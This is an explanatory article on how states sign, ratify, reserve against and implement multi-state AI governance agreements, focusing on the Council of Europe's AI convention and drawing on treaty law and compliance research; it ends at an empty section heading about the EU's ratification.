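# Uneven ratification and implementation of multi-state AI governance agreements

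## How states become bound by an agreement, and where they can stop short

Through multi-state agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments adopt common rules or principles for developing, selling and using AI systems. These agreements include treaties, European Union (EU) laws, export rules that allied governments try to align, and statements of principle with no legal force. Governments join them at different speeds, accept different parts of them and put very different amounts of effort into implementing them. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

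Some of these agreements cover how people use AI, while others cover what people need to build or access a model. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, stored as a file. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can copy and run the model. A company can also keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which allows the company to monitor users or cut them off. A government can therefore try to control AI through the chips, the weights or API access.

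### From negotiation to enforcement

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules on how states bind themselves. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a pact, protocol or convention can be a treaty.

Negotiation ends in adoption, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, describes as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. Every state that helped draft the treaty must agree, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are normally enough. Adoption fixes the text but does not bind any state to it. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), more than three months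 before the first states signed it.

States then sign the agreement. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without special authorization; anyone else needs a document granting it, called full powers. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide from the office that looks after more than 550 treaties, distinguishes two kinds of signature. With a simple signature, the usual kind, a state indicates that it intends to ratify later but takes on none of the treaty's positive duties yet. A definitive signature binds the state without any further step, but is rare outside treaties between two countries.

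Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, though the word is also confusingly used for a step in domestic politics. A parliament may have to approve a treaty before the government can commit the country, but the obligation to other states comes from depositing a signed instrument with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. The EU had to complete both steps for the AI convention. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* gives the European Parliament's vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU still had to approve after that, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. International law generally sets no deadline between signature and ratification. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect in a single step.

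A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for it to enter into force, because most treaties set a minimum level of participation. The AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. Other treaties require much more. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can prevent it from entering into force. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 considered market weight as well as the number of governments. For definitive entry into force, it needed 12 producer governments with at least 60 per cent of the votes set out in an annex, and 10 consumer governments that accounted for 60 per cent of world imports. If a treaty sets no minimum and the negotiators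 did not agree on one, all the negotiating states must consent to be bound before it enters into force.

Unless its text says otherwise, a treaty stays in force even if withdrawals take the number of parties below the minimum that was needed for it to enter into force. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and can usually end that arrangement by giving notice.

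Once a treaty enters into force, each party must perform it in good faith, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. These obligations do not by themselves change anything inside the country. In some legal systems a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law, while in others courts and officials cannot apply it until the legislature passes a statute. Implementation then requires an authority with legal powers, staff and a budget. Article 1 of the AI convention, published in the Dutch official gazette as *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2024), obliges each party to adopt or maintain measures that give effect to the text. Article 26 also requires each party to set up or designate an independent oversight mechanism with "the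 necessary powers, expertise and resources".

Within a country, a national authority enforces the rules by investigating, ordering changes and imposing penalties. States have weaker tools for enforcing an agreement against each other. A treaty may require regular reports, or provide for arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances went further and adopted a detailed non-compliance procedure in 1992.

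Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides fallback remedies for a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might, any party other than the offender can suspend its own performance. All of these remedies reduce the treaty's obligations further, so they are awkward to use against a state that wanted fewer obligations in the first place.

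### What a signature alone requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of that treaty. The duty lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 18 prescribes no particular form for making that intention clear. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

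Article 18 bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's purpose, but a signatory can fall far short of the treaty's standards without violating the article. If a treaty capped each state's stock of some weapon, a signatory that rushed to triple its stock before ratifying would plausibly violate Article 18, but one that simply delayed its reductions would not. It is harder to think of an act that would violate Article 18 in the case of the AI convention, since most of the convention's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures that suit each party's legal system. Portfolio places a signature of the convention between full legal obligation and a political gesture made for show. For a signatory that has no AI legislation and plans none, signing is probably closer to the gesture.

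### Reservations, declarations and states outside the treaty

A reservation is a statement that a state makes when it signs or ratifies a treaty, to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Any statement with that aim is a reservation, even if it is headed "understanding" or "declaration". A treaty can forbid all reservations, as the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court does, or permit only those it lists. If the treaty does not address reservations, a state may make any that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

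If one state exempts itself from a clause, the states that accept the exemption are also free of that clause in their dealings with it, but not with each other. States have at least twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. An objection stops the treaty from operating between the two states only if the objecting state announces that it wants that result.

A declaration, as the term is used here, is a state's choice between options that the treaty itself offers. The AI convention requires each party to declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with them through "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, and the text permits both. Treaty lawyers also speak of interpretative declarations, in which a state only explains how it reads a clause.

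States sometimes disagree over whether a statement is a declaration or a reservation. The United Nations handbook reproduces a 2010 objection to a "declaration" under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. In it, a new party had refused to be bound by any provision that might be incompatible with its own rules. The objecting state called this a reservation, and a void one, because it left unclear how far the new party meant to honour its obligations.

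Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. Without consent, a treaty rule can bind outsiders only if it becomes customary international law. The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, so its rules bind states that never ratified it only as custom. A hold-out, meaning a state that stays outside an agreement whose success depends on its participation, therefore does not breach the agreement, and the parties have no claim against it under the treaty.

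### Seven points at which a state can stop short

A state can leave the path from negotiation to enforcement at any of these points:

1. It does not sign. Australia, Argentina and Mexico took part in drafting the AI convention, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*, and none of them was among the signatories in October 2026.
2. It signs but does not ratify. The United Kingdom signed the AI convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024; the Dutch Treaty Database showed no British ratification in October 2026.
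3. It ratifies with opt-outs. Many states have attached reservations to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 that make their duties under it subject to domestic law.
4. It passes no domestic law. A state might ratify the AI convention and give people no legal route for complaining about an AI system that has violated their rights, although Article 14 calls for one.
5. It passes a law but names or funds no authority. The same state might create a right to complain and never decide which office receives the complaints, or hand the task to an office with no staff to spare.
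6. It has an authority that does not enforce. The office might open, register complaints for years and never order a company or a ministry to change anything.
7. It withdraws or reverses its policy. A protocol to the 1966 Covenant allows any party to leave on three months' notice, and the United Nations handbook records that a state has used the clause.

The examples at points 4 to 6 are imaginary, and real cases of these kinds are harder to spot than the others. Signatures, ratifications, reservations and formal withdrawals all go to a depositary, who notifies the other states, but the depositary doesn't record facts such as a regulator having only two employees. To find those, an outsider has to look at statute books, budgets and case files, or rely on what governments report about themselves. Article 24 of the AI convention requires the first such report within two years of a state becoming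 a party.

The points also differ legally. A state at point 3 may comply fully with everything it accepted, if its reservation is valid, while a state at points 4 to 6 has accepted a duty and at best partly complies with it.

Many treaties contain a clause that allows withdrawal. Where there is none, a party can leave with the consent of all the others, or on twelve months' notice if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. The 1966 Covenant has no such clause, and the UN Secretary-General, as its depositary, has taken the view that a party can leave only by one of those two routes. A government can reverse its policy more simply by repealing the implementing law and remaining a party, though this puts it in breach of the treaty.

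### Which points apply to which kind of arrangement

Only a treaty has all seven.

| Stopping point | Treaty | EU regulation | Coordinated national controls | Non-binding declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not sign | Yes | No | Yes, by not joining | Yes, by not endorsing |
| 2. Does not ratify | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Opts out of parts | Yes, if the treaty allows it | Only under an existing EU opt-out | No | No |
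| 4. No domestic law | Yes | Only where the regulation needs national rules | Yes | Yes, without breach |
| 5. No authority or funds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without breach |
| 6. No enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without breach |
| 7. Withdraws or reverses | Yes, under the exit rules | Only by leaving the EU | Yes, at will | Yes, at will |

Directly binding supranational law is made by an organisation above the state and applies inside member states without their separate consent. The EU is the main example. Under Article 288 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Member states gave their consent when they joined, so national parliaments have nothing to ratify. A few states have standing exemptions in certain fields, so some regulations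 do not cover the whole Union, as EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* notes. A regulation such as the EU's AI Act still depends on national authorities, so a state can stop short at points 5 and 6. An EU directive fixes a result and leaves each state to write its own law, as EUR-Lex explains, so a state can also stop short at point 4.

Coordinated national controls are rules that several governments adopt separately, each under its own law, after agreeing to act together. Export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, often work this way. The agreement is usually a political understanding, not a treaty. If a government controls fewer items than its partners, it has a gap in its domestic law (point 4) rather than a reservation, because there is no shared legal text to reserve against. It can also loosen its rules at any time, subject only to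 its own procedures and its partners' displeasure.

A non-binding declaration is a standalone text, unlike the declarations that states attach to treaties. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations rather than creating obligations, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). A government that endorses such a text and then passes no law may have broken a promise, but it has not violated international law. A text's status can change. The UN General Assembly did not intend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to be binding, but the declaration's provisions have since become binding as customary international law.

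## Why states stay out or comply only in part

A government that never ratifies an agreement, or ratifies it but leaves its regulator without staff, may be unwilling to carry it out, unable to, or just slow. Outsiders have trouble telling these causes apart, but they call for different responses. Money and training help a state that lacks capacity, but a state that prefers to break the rules can accept both and keep breaking them. AI agreements are too new to show which problem is more common, so the best evidence comes from older treaties on weapons, trade, pollution and currency.

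### Unclear rules, weak capacity and slow change

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They acknowledge that they are assuming states tend to comply, because nobody can measure how often states obey international law in general. They give the example of Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, making it unclear how to score its compliance. They find the assumption plausible because states negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, officials follow standing rules rather than reassessing whether to comply each time, and governments feel some obligation to keep their word.

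If so, most violations must have a more innocent cause than defiance. One is that treaty language is often ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, trade lawyers under the Nixon administration devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers nominally volunteered to limit their sales to the United States. Because Washington had not imposed a quota itself, it was debatable whether it had broken the treaty. The AI convention lets states use "other appropriate measures" for private companies, and that wording is at least as open to interpretation.

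States may also lack the capacity to do what they promised. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions means changing what power companies and drivers do, which takes legislation, inspectors, scientific judgment and money. Agreements on AI mostly resemble the second case, since private companies do much of the work that governments want to regulate. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting substances, as it required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help. Rich states can fall short too. International inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West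 Germany, although both countries had export controls meant to prevent this.

Finally, economies and ministries take years to adjust, so a state moving toward compliance can look like a violator in the meantime. Negotiators often plan for this by starting with weak duties. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for CFC consumption to fall to half its 1986 level by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end it by the same date.

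Chayes and Chayes also deny that a treaty needs perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour, and treaty partners can be similarly tolerant. The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, because the central bargain, that neither side would deploy a missile defence, still held.

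The capacity explanation fails when a capable state breaks a clear rule. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) collects such cases. The Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars allowed states to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. In international fisheries, the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Most GATT violations had more to do with the political rewards for protecting domestic industries than with confusion or poverty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom acknowledge that they deliberately chose these cases as counterexamples, so the cases show that states break rules out of self-interest, but not how often. Chayes and Chayes have no representative count either.

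### Easy treaties and willing members

A more damaging objection would hold even if every state complied with every treaty. Governments tend to choose treaties that are easy to comply with, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties required little. Downs and his co-authors illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She finds few mistakes at fifteen concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras had switched to easier pieces.

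Compliance rates do not measure depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-kept treaties are shallow by this measure. The second Strategic Arms Limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Even the Montreal Protocol looks less impressive, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it.

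Depth is hard to measure, however, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treaty. The arms treaties of the late cold war and its aftermath are awkward for the theory because they made no provision for enforcement, yet one of them cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline no longer exists. That is reasonable, but a critic could use a similar argument to discount almost any inconvenient case.

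States choose which treaties to join as well as what goes into them. The best-known test of this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty, under which a state promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746) for states that had not.

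Much of the change behind that gap came before states made the commitment, so the gap is weaker evidence of a treaty effect than it appears. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and in those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The IMF helped to produce this pattern by urging members to lift their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had controlled for measurable differences between states and estimated that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein added a statistical correction for unmeasurable differences, such as political will, and concluded that the legal obligation had little power to constrain states by itself.

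Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. It screens because ratification carries a political burden that mainly governments intending to comply will accept. It constrains because a government that has staked its reputation on a promise will try harder than others to comply when circumstances worsen. Even compliance before joining may be an effect of the treaty, if a government lifts its restrictions so that it can join without embarrassment.

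Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. They put von Stein's corrected estimate at 13 percentage points, down from 27, and attribute most of the drop to choices in her model other than the selection correction, especially how it handles the time since a state's last restriction. When they ran her model without the correction, the effect for a state that had just had restrictions was 13.7 points; with the correction, it was 9.8. One of her variables also predicts signature almost perfectly, which means her method would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. When Simmons and Hopkins instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original one.

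Matching also cannot establish how much the commitment itself affects compliance, because it pairs states only on measured characteristics, and political will is not one of them. Both sides agree that willing states are more likely to join, but their main estimates of the commitment's effect differ by a factor of about two. Screening was probably unusually strong in the IMF case, because the fund discouraged members from signing before they were ready. Chayes and Chayes concede that some states joined human-rights treaties with no serious intention of complying.

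Assessments of AI agreements should consider what each state had to change to comply. A state whose laws already satisfy an agreement can ratify early and with little effort, so its later compliance is weak evidence that the agreement works.

### Free-riding and the size of an agreement

A state may want an agreement to succeed and still stay out of it. If it benefits from other states' restraint whether or not it joins, it can leave the restraint to them, which economists call free-riding. No world government can force states to join or stay, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994) built two models of environmental agreements under this constraint. In both, agreements could improve little on the outcome without cooperation when many countries shared the resource.

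The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an earlier version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each country *i* chooses an amount *qᵢ* of pollution to cut and receives a net benefit of

*ωQ − cqᵢ²/2*

where *Q* is the total cut by all ten, *ω* is what each country gains from every unit of it, and *c* determines how steeply a country's costs rise as it cuts more. With *ω* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, a country that considers only its own benefit cuts 40 units. If all ten maximised their joint benefit, each would cut 400, and each country's net benefit would rise from 3,800 to 20,000.

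When only some countries join, the members maximise their joint benefit and each outsider maximises its own. With three members, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. A member has no reason to leave, because it would still get 4,600 once the remaining two responded by cutting less. The agreement therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Cooperation is harder with more countries, because when one of many defects, the others lose little and so have little reason to respond strongly. But *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) later found that full cooperation can be unsustainable among three countries on one problem and sustainable among 200 on another.

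### An example with ten states

A simpler example shows what different treaty clauses can do. Suppose when a state restrains itself, such as by not building a risky kind of AI system, it gives up 4 units of benefit and every state, including itself, gains 1.

| States that restrain themselves | Result for each of them | Result for each other state | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
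| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

Suppose that when any one of ten states shows restraint, it loses 4 and every state, including itself, gains 1. If all ten show restraint, each ends up with 6, but a state that does so alone ends up with −3. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 3 if it shows no restraint, because it avoids the loss of 4 and gives up only the gain of 1 from its own restraint. Without a treaty, then, no state shows restraint.

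Suppose the ten states write a treaty that takes effect at five members and lapses below five. Five states join and get 1 each, while the five outside get 5 each. No state gains by switching, because a member that left would end the treaty and drop from 1 to 0, and an outsider that joined would drop from 5 to 2. Together, the ten states get half the possible total.

The lapse clause is essential here because a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the minimum. Without the clause, one of the five members could leave and raise its payoff from 1 to 4 while the other four kept their promises, and they would soon be tempted to leave too. Even with the clause, nothing determines which five states join. Each would rather stay out while others join, and if they all wait, the treaty never takes effect.

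A threshold of ten removes this temptation, because each state gets 6 if it joins and 0 if it does not. But it also lets any state block the treaty. Ten identical states would have no reason to do so, but suppose one of them gives up 11 through restraint instead of 4. That state would end up with −1 under the treaty, so it refuses to join, and the other nine get nothing, although they could have had 5 each by going ahead without it. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 is open to the same problem.

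Members can instead impose a penalty on outsiders, such as a ban on trade with them. Once the treaty is in force, joining would otherwise leave an outsider 3 worse off on balance, however many members there are. Any penalty above 3 therefore makes joining the better choice, and all ten states join. If hold-outs also gain a competitive advantage worth 2, perhaps by selling what the members have given up, the penalty must exceed 5.

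The example treats states as identical, but a state with a large AI industry would give up more by joining than a state with none, and its absence would do more harm. The FAO notes that differences between countries make it easier to see who would join, since some gain more than others, but there may then be several stable outcomes. The example also assumes that every member is able to comply and that everyone can see who does, so it leaves out cheating, verification and the capacity problems that Chayes and Chayes describe. Finally, it assumes that each government decides only once and that no companies lobby it.

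The model assumes that members lose nothing by imposing the penalty. In practice, a state that cuts off trade with a hold-out loses that trade too. Each new member raises each existing member's payoff by only 1, so a member that had to give up more than 1 to recruit a hold-out would prefer to leave it alone.

States that stay out of an agreement may later change their minds. In 1993, several states that had nuclear weapons or were suspected of seeking them were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had by then joined or said they would follow its rules. Chayes and Chayes judged that the treaty had survived despite the hold-outs.

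### How much difference penalties make

Downs and his co-authors argue that deeper agreements need heavier penalties. They model two states with tariffs of 100 per cent that agree to equal cuts. Each can respond to cheating by raising its own tariffs again. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The exact figures depend on the model's inputs, but the need for heavier penalties as cuts deepen does not.

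Their most vivid case is oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate or turn it away, and a single day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance with the equipment rule became almost perfect. However, the new rule brought not only stronger penalties but also easier detection, since an inspector can check a ship's tanks in port far more easily than anyone can catch a discharge in mid-ocean. Chayes and Chayes could fairly attribute part of the improvement to transparency, which they also favour.

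The history of trade rules supports the same conclusion. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling against it. GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, automatically authorises retaliation unless the offender stops or pays compensation, or the members unanimously reject the ruling. Downs and his colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without this change.

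Chayes and Chayes object that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Downs and his colleagues attribute the rarity of sanctions to political leaders' self-interest. Leaders know that an industry may one day reward them for breaking a trade rule, so they agree on penalties that prevent constant cheating but still allow it when the reward is large enough. Technical assistance would not solve this problem, but a smaller membership might if it excluded the states most likely to cheat and let the rest set and enforce higher standards.

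Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, compared the effects of treaties across many fields of international law. They found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to the team leader's account for Democracy Without Borders, and pooled the results of the 82 better-quality ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties in other fields, including the environment and human rights, mostly did not. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to improve results in these weaker fields.

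This is the broadest evidence in favour of enforcement, but it does not prove that adding an enforcement clause to a weak treaty would make it effective. Such clauses are not assigned at random, and if governments accept them mainly where they already intend to comply, the clauses will look more effective than they are, which is von Stein's problem again. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman write only that enforcement "could" help, and that caution seems right. The review also found that successful treaties work through socialisation and norms rather than through longer-term legal processes, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's account of how governments behave.

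A treaty can also fail to achieve its aim even when every member complies. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

Trade treaties may succeed partly because members can easily withhold the main benefit. A government can close its market to one offender and leave it open to everyone else, but it cannot keep cleaner air from a country that goes on polluting. AI agreements involve both kinds of benefit. Members can deny chips or model access to a state that stays out, but if their restraint makes AI less dangerous, that state is safer too.

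## The Council of Europe's AI convention: signed widely, ratified slowly

The Council of Europe's AI convention is also known as CETS 225, after its number in the organisation's treaty series. Governments began negotiating it in 2022, and Sud.ua notes that the United States, Canada and Japan took part alongside European states. Ten signatories signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Eunews reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, hoped ratifications would follow quickly. More than two years later, the convention had one ratification.

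### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes chatbots and the software banks use to score loan applicants. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities that develop or use such systems, and to private companies acting on their behalf.

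Suppose a welfare office uses software to help decide who loses a benefit. Under Article 14, the party must have measures to ensure that the office documents the system, that claimants get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. Article 16 requires measures to identify and reduce the system's risks, including monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. If claimants deal with a chatbot, the party must "seek to ensure" that they know it is not a person. Seven further articles set out general principles: dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.

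Much of this wording is soft. Because a party must "adopt or maintain" measures, a state whose laws on discrimination, data protection and administrative appeals already meet the requirements may have little to pass. It must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban, but it decides the outcome itself. For most rich democracies, the convention is probably shallow in Downs and his colleagues' sense. It may ask more of a state with weak data-protection law or no working complaints system.

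International supervision is also weak. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, would receive their reports, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes. It could not impose penalties, and the convention has no provision for taking disputes to court. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes.

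Critics can point to several exemptions. The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also "shall not be required" to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption comes with an "understanding" that the state will still respect international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. The treaty names no one to decide whether a face-recognition system at railway stations, for example, protects national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with rights. Most of the work of training a new model therefore falls outside the treaty until someone makes the model available.

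Because the text is so flexible, the negotiators could be strict about reservations. They permitted only one, which lets a federal state limit its duties to fit the division of powers between its central government and its states, provinces or cantons. The convention always binds the central government. Canada, Switzerland and the United States could all use this clause, but on 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed no state that had done so.

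### Three answers on private companies

Human-rights treaties traditionally bind governments and reach companies only through them. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe shaped how it covers public authorities and private actors. Under Article 3(1)(b), every party must address the risks from companies that are not working for the state. When it signs or ratifies, each party declares whether it will do so by applying chapters II to VI of the convention or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice at any time.

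Three signatories had made this declaration by 23 October 2026.

| Party | Date of declaration | Choice | Means it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, at signature | Apply chapters II to VI to companies | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, at signature | Take other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | 15 May 2026, at ratification | Apply chapters II to VI to companies | The AI Act; other EU law may also apply |

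Norway's declaration is a single sentence and sets no limits. Once Norway ratifies, it will have to apply the convention's principles in full to private companies, whatever law it uses to do so.

The EU made a similar promise with two qualifications. It will apply the chapters to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, and will do so "through the implementation of" the AI Act, its own AI regulation. This wording ties a treaty duty to a law that the EU can amend alone. If the Act imposes almost nothing on some kind of private system, the EU could argue that the treaty requires nothing more. Another party could reply that the principles still apply and that the EU must apply them through some other law. The declaration's reference to other EU law gives that reply some support, but the EU's reading seems more natural.

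Ukraine committed itself to the least because it did not name its measures, which need only be consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. It also excluded the territory occupied by Russia until it regains control there, which reflects inability rather than unwillingness.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the choice a "get-out clause" for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness, but thinks its flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because every party must address risks from companies. In practice, however, an outsider would struggle to prove that a state's measures were not "appropriate". Of the three signatories that have declared a choice so far, two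 chose the stricter option. The other 18, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, have not announced a choice.

### Who has signed, and what is still missing

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch record listed 21 signatories. Fifteen were member states of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The other six were the EU and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Eleven of the 21 signed after the opening day: one in 2024, seven in 2025 and three in 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

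Thirty-one of the Council's 46 members had not signed. They were the 27 EU member states, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, three of them from member states, either the 15 that have signed or others that sign later. If Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay all ratified, the convention would have six ratifications but still not be in force, because none of the five is a member state.

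A state's ratification counts the same whatever its size or the strength of its AI industry. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could be the three required member states, and Iceland the fourth state to ratify. Once the last required ratification is deposited, three months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four states had ratified on 23 October 2026, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

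Some websites report ratifications that do not appear in the official record. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that the treaty had reached its ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but the official record shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed and that France has not signed. Entry into force on 1 November 2025 would also have required a fifth ratification in July 2025, but a notice from the Council of Europe (2026) dates the first ratification, by the EU, to 15 May 2026.

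Lists of signatories can be wrong too. In late 2024, DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024) included Canada, Australia, Japan and Mexico among ten signatories. Canada and Japan did not sign until February 2025, and Australia and Mexico still had not signed in October 2026. All four had helped draft the treaty, so the error probably came from confusing negotiating with signing.

Slow ratification also keeps most of the world's governments from joining. Only Council members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft the convention can sign it. Any other state needs an invitation to accede, which the Council can issue only after the convention has entered into force and all its parties have agreed.

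### What the EU's ratification means for its 27 members

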